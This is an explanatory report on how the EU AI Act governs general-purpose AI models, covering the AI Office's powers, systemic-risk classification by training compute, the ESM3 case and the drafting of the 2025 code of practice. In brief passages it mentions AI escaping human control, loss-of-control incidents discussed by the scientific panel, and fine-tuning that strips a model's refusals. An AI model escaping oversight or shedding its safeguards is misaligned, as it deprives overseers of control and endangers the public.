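# Powers and responsibilities of regulators that evaluate general-purpose AI models and monitor markets

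## The bodies that supervise general-purpose AI models

A general-purpose AI model performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and companies can build it into many products, such as chatbots, coding assistants and software agents that carry out tasks on their own. In the European Union, the 2024 AI Act governs these models. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on them through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, obtain access to models for testing, require changes and, in serious cases, require a company to withdraw a model from the market. The law firm Wilson Sonsini puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Several governments outside the EU also have bodies that examine these models, but many of those bodies lack such powers.

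### Models and systems

The AI Act has one set of rules for models and another for the products that run on them, and the division of work among regulators follows that split. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, is an AI system, a product with an interface, user accounts, filters and a search function. It runs on a model such as GPT-5, which *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, gives as an example of a general-purpose model alongside Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3. OpenAI also sells access to its models, so an airline can build a customer-service assistant, which is a separate AI system, on the same model that ChatGPT uses.

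The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current legal definitions, which are broader than the example. An AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality" and can go into a variety of downstream systems. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* cites a rule of thumb from the Act's preamble that a model is general enough if it has at least a billion parameters (the numerical values that training adjusts) and learned from a large amount of data by self-supervision, that is, without people labelling the examples. A model that handles only images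 or only audio can also qualify if it is flexible enough.

The rules on systems depend on what the system is for. Software that ranks job applicants carries heavier duties than software that recommends films. The rules on models apply whatever the eventual use, because the airline in the example cannot inspect how OpenAI trained GPT-5, and a dangerous capability in the model may turn up in every product built on it.

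Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or other body that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of business, for payment or free. The duties apply wherever the provider is based. As the European Commission reads the Act, a company that builds its model into its own product, such as a chatbot, and offers that product in the EU has normally placed the model on the market, even if it does not offer the model separately. An exception applies only if the company uses the model purely for internal processes that are not essential to anything it supplies to others, the use does not affect people's rights, and the model is not among those that pose systemic risk.

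A company that builds a system on a model is a downstream provider. This includes an airline that builds on another company's model, and OpenAI when it builds ChatGPT on its own model. A downstream company that modifies a model, for instance by training it further on its own data, may become the provider of a new model. It then has to document only the modification.

### The AI Office and the Commission

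The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) set up the AI Office less than seven weeks after negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act, which the Office enforces, and months before the Act was adopted. The Commission wanted preparations to begin at once, and the decision took effect on 21 February 2024. The Office is part of the Commission's digital policy department, the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, rather than a separate agency, and it works under that department's annual management plan.

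The decision gave the Office a long list of tasks. Those that concern general-purpose models are to:

- develop tools, methods and benchmarks for measuring what models can do, above all the very large ones, and conduct evaluations when it investigates a possible breach;
- watch for unforeseen risks from models, respond to alerts from scientific experts, and collect complaints;
- "monitor the evolution of AI markets and technologies";
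- consult scientists, educators, citizens, civil society, employers and unions regularly, and run forums for AI developers and for the open-source community;
- encourage and facilitate codes of practice, which are voluntary documents on how to meet the legal duties, and monitor how companies carry them out;
- contribute to the Commission's cooperation with other countries and international organisations.

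Monitoring markets, in this list, means tracking who is building what and where the technology is going. Market surveillance, by contrast, means checking whether products on sale comply with the law and ordering their correction or removal if they do not. The Office now does some of both. The same decision also tasked it with supporting the roll-out of trustworthy AI and the EU's competitiveness, so it is expected both to investigate AI companies and to help the industry grow.

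The legal powers belong to the European Commission, not the AI Office. Article 88 of the Act, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce Chapter V", the chapter on general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust the work to the Office. The Act's definitions also describe the Office as a "function" of the Commission and treat every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Commission therefore issues any fine over a model, while the Office investigates, tests and helps prepare the decision.

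According to the European Commission's *Recital 162*, these powers are held in one place to make the best use of expertise at EU level. Christoph (2026) argues in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that central enforcement also avoids the fragmentation that has slowed cases under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which national authorities enforce across 27 countries. This argument applies to models, but Marcelin notes that researchers still see national enforcement as the dominant pattern for the Act as a whole and expect it to be uneven.

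### National authorities, the AI Board and the scientific panel

Each member state must designate at least two kinds of authority. A notifying authority approves the independent bodies that assess high-risk AI systems before sale. A market surveillance authority checks systems already on the market. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* lists its powers: obtaining a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, requesting corrective measures, and imposing penalties. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority. It has no power of its own over the model a system is built on, but it can ask the Commission to act on the model if it needs that to complete its work.

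In July 2026 the EU moved part of the supervision of systems to Brussels as well. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), part of a package of amendments under the name Digital Omnibus, the AI Office supervises systems that come from the same company or corporate group as the underlying model, with exceptions such as sectors that have their own supervisors. It also supervises systems inside the very large online platforms and search engines that the EU regulates under its Digital Services Act. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' own privacy watchdog, oversees the AI systems that those institutions use. The resulting split looks like this:

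| Under supervision | Example | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | GPT-5 | Commission, through the AI Office |
| A system from the same company as its model | ChatGPT | AI Office, with some exceptions |
| A system inside a very large platform or search engine | An assistant within a large social network | AI Office |
| A system that another company builds on the model | An airline's customer-service assistant | National market surveillance authority |
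| A system that an EU institution uses | A drafting tool at an EU agency | European Data Protection Supervisor |

Member states were slow to name their national authorities. The deadline for naming them and a single point of contact was 2 August 2025. In March 2026, by Marcelin's count, the Commission's list included only eight of the 27 contact points, and the Commission marked some of its entries as still awaiting final adoption. When enforcement began in August 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) still reminded readers that national authorities need to be properly designated and adequately resourced.

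The AI Board consists of one representative from each member state, and one of the states chairs it. The European Data Protection Supervisor and the European Economic Area countries outside the EU attend as observers. According to the European Commission, the Board met ten times between September 2024 and 18 November 2026. It discusses draft guidelines and legislation, helps national authorities coordinate, and, with the Commission, assesses whether a code of practice is adequate. It cannot investigate or fine companies. The AI Office, which the Board advises, is also its secretariat, so the Board depends on it to organise meetings and prepare papers.

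The scientific panel provides technical advice. The Commission appointed its 60 independent experts on 1 June 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel and an Advisory Forum, a larger body for industry, civil society and academia. Panel members serve renewable 24-month terms in a personal capacity, and most work at universities. No more than three may be nationals of the same country. Members need not be European, and the Commission lists some from Canada, the United States, China, Egypt and Australia. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher, and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës of Belgium. Members' fields include measuring model capabilities, assessing risk, cyber offence, and measuring the computing power used in training.

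The panel advises the AI Office on which models pose systemic risk and how to test them, and national authorities can ask for its help. It can also, on its own initiative, adopt a qualified alert, which is a formal warning to the Office that a model may pose a systemic risk. Such an alert can lead the Office to test the model itself, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models. The agenda also covered how far humans can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its own successors. The Office also has a Lead Scientific Adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, who is listed as a member of the panel.

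### What providers owe

Every provider of a general-purpose model has four basic duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, it must:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and hand this to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give downstream providers enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties;
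- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting the notices by which rights holders reserve their works;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers have to publish only the training summary. They can keep the technical documentation on file until an authority asks for it, and confidentiality rules protect it afterwards. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to prepare either set of documentation if they publish the weights (a model's learned parameters), the architecture and usage information. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary.

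That exemption ends where systemic risk begins. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm across the EU that arises from the capabilities or reach of the most advanced models, which the Act identifies chiefly by the amount of computation in their training. The European Commission gives as examples cyberattacks, AI that escapes human control, the manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological material. Providers of these models have four further duties, in the wording of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

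- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The provider carries out the evaluation in this list. A separate article allows the AI Office to run its own tests, which it can use to check what the company has reported. Under the Act's general definition, a serious incident is one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. That definition refers to incidents and malfunctions of AI systems, although Article 55 places the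 reporting duty on providers of models.

Some of this work has to start before release. The Act generally does not regulate research and development before a product reaches the market, but a provider that kept no records cannot document a model's training afterwards, and Article 55 expressly covers risks from a model's development. The European Commission expects talks with the providers of the most advanced models to begin early in development. The timing matters more for an open-source model, because a company cannot easily add safeguards after publishing the weights.

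### When duties and powers took effect

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to every general-purpose model that a provider places on the EU market from that date. During the first year the Office could ask questions and receive reports, but it could not punish anyone for a breach until its formal powers began on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply. One company may therefore have two models on sale under different timetables, and Wilson Sonsini advises providers to establish and document which of their models the rules already cover. The amendments of July 2026 postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

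### Compulsion and agreement

Christoph describes August 2026 as the point at which the AI Office went from engaging informally with providers to being able to compel them. A provider that refuses the Commission's formal request for access to its model risks a fine. Many of the Office's counterparts abroad lack such powers. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, for example, tests advanced models by agreement with the companies that make them. It can negotiate for earlier or deeper access, but a company can refuse without breaking the law.

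In practice, the Office also works by agreement for as long as that gets results. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls technical compliance dialogues, its informal exchanges with providers about how they meet their duties, "a first tool of choice", and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. The dialogues began in the year when the Office had no formal powers and have continued since. Since August 2026, if a company withholds something, the Office can legally demand it.

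## How a model is classified as posing systemic risk

A provider has the four extra duties, and loses the open-source exemption, only if its model is classified as posing systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 51* gives two ways a model can qualify. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which the AI Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The second is for the Commission to decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The first depends mostly on how much computation was used in training, because the law presumes high-impact capabilities in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs). A FLOP is a single arithmetical step, such as multiplying two numbers.

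### Calculating training compute

Training compute is the number of these operations that go into making a model. For many large language models a short formula comes close:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often part of a word. The 6 is there because training takes roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to work out how the parameters should change. The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, it gives

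6 × (1 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

which is 20% above the threshold. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their peak speed, would need about four weeks for the job.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also let a provider estimate compute from its hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds of use, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. With either method, the provider must believe its estimate is accurate within 30%. For the model above, that margin runs from 0.84 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^25, so acceptable estimates could fall on either side of the threshold.

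As a general rule, providers must count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples of what to include and what to leave out:

| Counts | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and adversarial testing |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the provider throws away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
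| Training other models whose weights go into the new one | Training a larger model from which the new one learns by imitation |

The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run starts as work on the same model. Later training can therefore take a model over the compute threshold, so providers whose models start below it have to keep counting the compute they use.

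### Notification and rebuttal

Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold or the provider learns that it will. Companies reserve chips and money well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins, and to notify it then if the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations. The notification gives the amount of compute to two significant digits and explains how the provider calculated it. Providers file it through EU SEND, a secure platform for documents, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

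When it notifies the Commission, the provider may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. Its evidence can include benchmark scores, or forecasts of them if training is not finished, and the Commission strongly advises adding details of the architecture, the data and the tools the model will use. The Commission then assesses whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of notification. That standard rises as the field advances, so capabilities that count as high-impact one year may not the next. The Commission also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so the provider of a model at 1.2 × 10^25 has a stronger case than the provider of one at 10^26.

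The Commission classifies a model by its underlying capabilities, even if the provider has trained it to refuse questions about weapons. Such safeguards count only later, towards the provider's duty to reduce the risk.

Filing a rebuttal does not suspend the provider's duties. Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it see its file and respond. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the extra duties end when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if its information turns out to have been substantially incomplete or wrong.

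### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. It applies the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, the text of which appears in Prighter's *Annex XIII* and on artificialintelligenceact.eu:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
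- training compute, or stand-ins such as estimated cost, time or energy use;
- the types of input and output, with "biological sequences" as an example;
- benchmark results, including how well the model adapts to new tasks, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use;
- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
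- the number of registered end-users.

The annex lists seven criteria but doesn't weight them or set a minimum score. *Recital 111* calls for an "overall assessment", which gives the European Commission wide discretion. The Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive for the models behind AI agents. Popularity also matters, but passing 10,000 business users establishes only that a model meets one of the criteria, high impact on the market.

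If the Commission designates a model on these criteria, the extra duties start when the provider learns of the decision. The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold if its provider never sent a notification. In that case, the duties apply from the day the model met the condition, and the provider may be fined for failing to notify the Commission.

Six months after its model is designated, a provider can ask the Commission to reassess the designation against the criteria in Annex XIII. The request must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets, but it sets no date for the first list.

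### The guidelines of July 2025

Only a general-purpose model can be classified as posing systemic risk, so a company must first determine whether its model is general-purpose. The guidelines turn the preamble's rule of thumb of a billion parameters into an indicative criterion: the model's training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP, and it can generate text or speech, or produce images or video from text. The draft set the compute threshold at 10^22 FLOP, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*. The Commission raised it after deciding that several small academic models in its reference sample were unrepresentative. The eight models it used in the final version have 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters and took 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train.

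When the guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be. Some of these may still fall outside the definition. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even at 10^24 FLOP. A model that fails the criterion can still qualify if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

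Under a second criterion, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. For the 100-billion-parameter model above, which took 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is 4 × 10^24. By the same formula, reaching it would require training on about 6.7 trillion further tokens. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens of customer-service transcripts would take 6 × 10^20 operations, less than a six-thousandth of the threshold.

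If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 if the original poses systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it does not. A company that exceeds the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model takes on the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission itself.

The European Commission concedes that few modifications currently use a third of the original model's training compute, and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking". The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and compute is a weak guide to systemic risk. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals could make it much more dangerous while using only a tiny fraction of that compute. Because the criterion is only indicative, the Commission could still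 treat the company that modified the model as a provider. In its *General FAQ*, though, the Commission assures developers that most fine-tuning falls outside the rules.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines and can amend them without new legislation. Their download page lists only the version of 18 July 2025, which contains the 10^23 and one-third figures. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission gave further answers in 2026 on how a modifier's duties vary with the extent of the change and the modifier's control over the resulting system. The 10^25 threshold is in the Act itself, and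 the Digital Omnibus amendments of July 2026 did not change it.

### What the threshold misses

The case for a compute threshold is mainly practical. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that a company can estimate compute before it trains a model but can test the model's capabilities only afterwards. Training with more compute also costs more, so a threshold spares small developers, and research has found that models generally become more capable as compute rises. Erben and colleagues consider compute the best proxy available before deployment.

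A provider can calculate the number more easily than a regulator can verify it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the rules rely on self-reported figures. Erben and colleagues discuss how outsiders could check these figures by comparing the hardware estimate with the formula's result, protecting whistleblowers or monitoring large computing clusters. Finding an undeclared training run is harder than checking a declared one.

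Compute has also become a poorer guide to capability. Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the original training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. The Commission's counting rules leave out the compute that trained the teacher, so a company can distil a model far above the threshold into a capable one below it.

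A model can also become more capable after training by using more computation on each answer, as reasoning models do. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that the threshold does not account for this. The paper also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on other ways to build a frontier-level model under the threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models and fine-tuning a smaller one.

Legally, a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations already counts as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. But the Commission has said that, until it adopts further benchmarks, providers must notify it only under the compute threshold or the modification rule. The Commission would therefore have to find such a model itself or learn of it from the scientific panel.

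### The case of ESM3

Specialised models can escape classification for a different reason. EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 designs proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon and that the Act, as the Commission reads it, does not meaningfully regulate it.

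The paper offers only thin evidence that ESM3 could be dangerous. It divides a biological attack into seven steps and concludes that ESM3 could ease four of them: design, building, learning from tests and weaponisation. This conclusion is based on the model's documentation, not on experiments, and the paper acknowledges that Peppin and colleagues consider current biological tools unlikely to add to the real-world risk.

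The legal argument is stronger. The Act does not define "significant generality", so it is unclear whether a wide range of tasks within protein biology is enough. ESM3 has more than a billion parameters, which counts towards classifying it as general-purpose. However, it does not generate human language, and the guidelines list models of "physical systems" among their examples of models that are not general-purpose. Annex XIII lists biological sequences as a factor in designation, but the Commission can apply the annex only to a model that it already regards as general-purpose.

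Qureshi and colleagues appear to give the wrong compute figure for the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters and which researchers can download freely. They give 1.07 × 10^24 operations, but with the 771 billion training tokens they report, the formula gives only about 6.5 × 10^21. The published figure is a much better fit for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through the company's own filtered service. The downloadable version therefore probably fails the 10^23 criterion on compute as well as on language.

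This weakens one of the paper's four remedies, dropping or loosening the language requirement in the guidelines. That change would bring in the largest version of ESM3, but the version that is easiest to misuse would not meet the compute criterion. A second remedy is for the Commission to read "generality" broadly and designate ESM3 directly, which is possible because the guidelines allow for exceptional cases. Qureshi and colleagues would combine these two. They also suggest amending the Act so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, general-purpose or not, and using export controls or biosecurity law instead.

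### Changing the threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a measure that it adopts itself and that the European Parliament or the member states can block. Article 51 requires it to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, when this is necessary to keep up with the state of the art. Article 52 gives it the same power over the Annex XIII criteria. The Act sets no formula or timetable for these changes, so the Commission decides when one is necessary.

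Most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. Erben and colleagues advise using it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing it regularly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to lighten the burden on their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision.

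*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a proposal to raise the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, with periodic reviews. The presumption would then no longer apply to models between the two figures, including the 100-billion-parameter model in the example. The Commission would still have to designate distilled or specialised models one at a time. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that in April 2026 the Commission had not committed to any update, although tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months.

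## Consultation and codes of practice

Article 55 of the AI Act places extra duties on providers of models classified as posing systemic risk, but it does not specify which tests they must run or how much risk is acceptable. Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the article sets no deadline in days. The Act leaves such details to codes of practice and, later, to technical standards. The first code for general-purpose models was published in July 2025, after nine months in which companies, campaigners and academics pressed their views on the independent experts who wrote it. Outsiders can also influence the rules through public consultations and the Advisory Forum, a standing body.

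### Public consultations and the Advisory Forum

In a public consultation, the Commission publishes a draft and takes written comments until a closing date, but the comments do not bind it. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* covers a draft on how the Commission obtains access to models and conducts proceedings that may end in fines. Another consultation is open on a template for the fundamental-rights assessment that some organisations must complete before they use a high-risk AI system. Comments close on 15 January 2027, and organisations had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer to try out the template (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

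The Advisory Forum gives outsiders a permanent role in advising the European Commission and the AI Board. It covers the whole AI Act, so general-purpose models are only part of its work. The Commission chose 174 members from more than 700 applicants in civil society, academia and industry, for two-year terms renewable once. Five more seats belong permanently to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), the cybersecurity agency ENISA and Europe's three standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. FRA (2026) dates the first meeting to 19 June 2026.

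*Article 67* of the Act requires the Forum to meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report. The Forum may write opinions and recommendations at the request of the Commission or the Board. Unlike the scientific panel, it cannot issue qualified alerts, so it has no formal way to prompt the AI Office to examine a particular model.

The Forum was slow to start. Applications closed in September 2025, and on 29 April 2026 a group of civil society organisations and researchers wrote to Lucilla Sioli, head of the AI Office, complaining that they still had no results and no date for a first meeting (letter published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, ECNL, 2026). By the time the members joined in June, the Commission had been working for months on guidelines for prohibited practices and high-risk systems, the EU had largely settled the Digital Omnibus, and the code for general-purpose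 models was eleven months old.

The Advisory Forum's membership is also in dispute. The Act calls for a balance between industry, start-ups, civil society and academia. In *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026), ECNL counts 36 members from registered non-profit organisations, about a fifth of the 174, and asks whether the Forum will become "another lobbying avenue for AI businesses". Legal form is only a rough guide to whose interests a member represents, since many trade associations are non-profits and many universities are public bodies. Still, the count shows that campaigners for rights and the public interest can't win a vote alone.

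At the second meeting, in Brussels on 16 November 2026, the members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs for two years. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents the non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes, an executive at the Portuguese AI analytics company Starkdata, represents the commercial members. According to Uuk, the AI Office reported on its enforcement work, and smaller groups discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for the Forum's advice.

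### Drafting the 2025 code

The AI Office consulted on the code of practice before drafting began. It called for participants on 30 July 2024 and received almost 430 submissions to an opening consultation, a figure IEU Monitoring's *Meet the Chairs leading the development of the first General-Purpose AI Code* (2024) takes from the Commission's announcement. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online opening session on 30 September, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). They included model providers, companies that build on the models, civil society groups and academics.

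The participants divided into four working groups, on:

- transparency and copyright;
- identifying and assessing systemic risks;
- technical measures against those risks;
- how companies should organise themselves to manage them.

Thirteen independent experts, whom the AI Office appointed as chairs and vice-chairs, wrote the text. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists expertise, experience and independence among the criteria for choosing them, along with a mix of countries and genders. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on risk assessment, Yoshua Bengio the one on technical measures, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, the one on company governance. The code went through three drafts:

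| Version | Date | Basis and content |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Written from the opening consultation and other early contributions |
| Second draft | December 2024 | Revised after working-group meetings in the week of 18 November |
| Third draft | March 2025 | Two sets of promises for all providers and 16 for those with systemic-risk models; no more performance indicators |
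| Final code | 10 July 2025 | Three chapters, with ten sets of promises on systemic risk |

The final version of the code was due on 2 May, according to Jackson (2025) in *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*, but was published more than two months late. Providers therefore had just over three weeks before their legal duties began on 2 August 2025.

### The dispute over providers' access

Most of the thousand participants had little chance to speak. Each working group met on a different day in November 2024. At these meetings, the chairs reported on the draft, a selected "balanced set" of participants made remarks, and the rest took part through interactive tools, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. Model providers also had separate workshops. In the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*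 (2025), the chairs say they would gather comments for the final text through these workshops, the working groups and a written survey.

Two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in April 2025 that this arrangement gave the largest technology companies privileged access. They argued that the companies the code would govern could discuss its wording with the people writing it, while civil society groups had to make their case in crowded online meetings.

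The Commission answered that the process was open to everyone. It described each draft as reflecting the views of around 1,000 stakeholders, counting the working groups and the provider workshops together, and all of them could send written comments. The chairs of the safety groups likewise describe their text as the outcome of feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. Article 56 also supports the Commission's position, since it lets the AI Office invite all providers of general-purpose models to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process". Talking to providers separately is also useful in practice because few people outside these companies know how they train and test their models.

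The complaint still stands, because the separate workshops did take place and written comments are a poor substitute for conversation with a drafter. It is harder to establish whether the access changed the code. The third draft dropped the performance indicators, which outsiders could have used to measure whether a company was keeping its promises. Paul, Weiss, a law firm, found that the final code had "stripped back" detail on what a company's risk framework should contain and relied more on general principles. Both changes suited the providers, but the drafters may have had other reasons, such as keeping the text usable as the technology changes. The cut from 16 sets of promises to ten may also be partly the result of merging them.

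Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, recommended the code to companies as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and suited to their needs, in a statement reported by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That description did not help the case for the code's independence. However, Meta refused the finished code and xAI refused two of its three chapters, so the companies evidently did not get everything they wanted.

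### The transparency and copyright chapters

Two of the chapters are for every provider of a general-purpose model and correspond to duties in Article 53. The transparency chapter is largely a form, available for download from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, in which the provider records details such as the model's design, training and energy use. The form marks which entries are for downstream providers and which the model provider need only keep ready for the AI Office or national authorities.

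*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) sets out what a copyright policy should contain. A signatory promises to keep its web crawlers off piracy sites, not to circumvent paywalls, and to obey rights holders' machine-readable notices. It also promises to take steps against outputs that infringe copyright and to give rights holders a way to complain. According to the text on the Future of Life Institute's website, the chapter does not affect copyright law, so a publisher can still sue a company that fully complies with it.

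### The safety and security chapter

The third chapter is by far the longest and concerns only models with systemic risk. Its chairs assumed when writing it that between 5 and 15 companies would have to meet the duties it covers. It contains ten sets of promises, called commitments. These are separate from the commitments that the Commission can make legally binding on a provider during an investigation.

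A signatory begins with a safety and security framework, a document that sets out how it manages risk in all its models. As Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, lay down, the framework must describe:

- the points during development at which the company will run lighter tests, defined for instance by time or training compute;
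- the levels of risk it distinguishes, and the safeguards it would need at each;
- its estimate of when it will have a model that goes beyond the highest level any of its models has reached;
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead;
- who in the company is responsible for what.

The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before release. For example, if it notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans to release the model on 1 June, it must approve the framework by 29 March. After approving the framework, the company has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. It must reassess the framework at least once a year and record every time it did not follow it.

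The company must then carry out a full risk assessment of the model. It has to consider a wide range of possible harms, from major accidents to damage to democratic processes, and decide which are systemic risks of this model. It must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; help with large and sophisticated cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions.

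For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might come about and collects general evidence, such as incident records and expert interviews. It tests the model with at least state-of-the-art methods, including some open-ended testing for unexpected abilities. It then estimates how probable and severe the harm is. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate" instead of a number, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which reproduces the full text.

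The company must then decide, by its own criteria, whether the risk is acceptable. For each of the four compulsory risks, it defines measurable levels of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For example, one level might cover a model that helps a novice grow a known pathogen, and the next a model that helps an expert design a new one. The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model's capabilities and users may get round safeguards. It may go ahead if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

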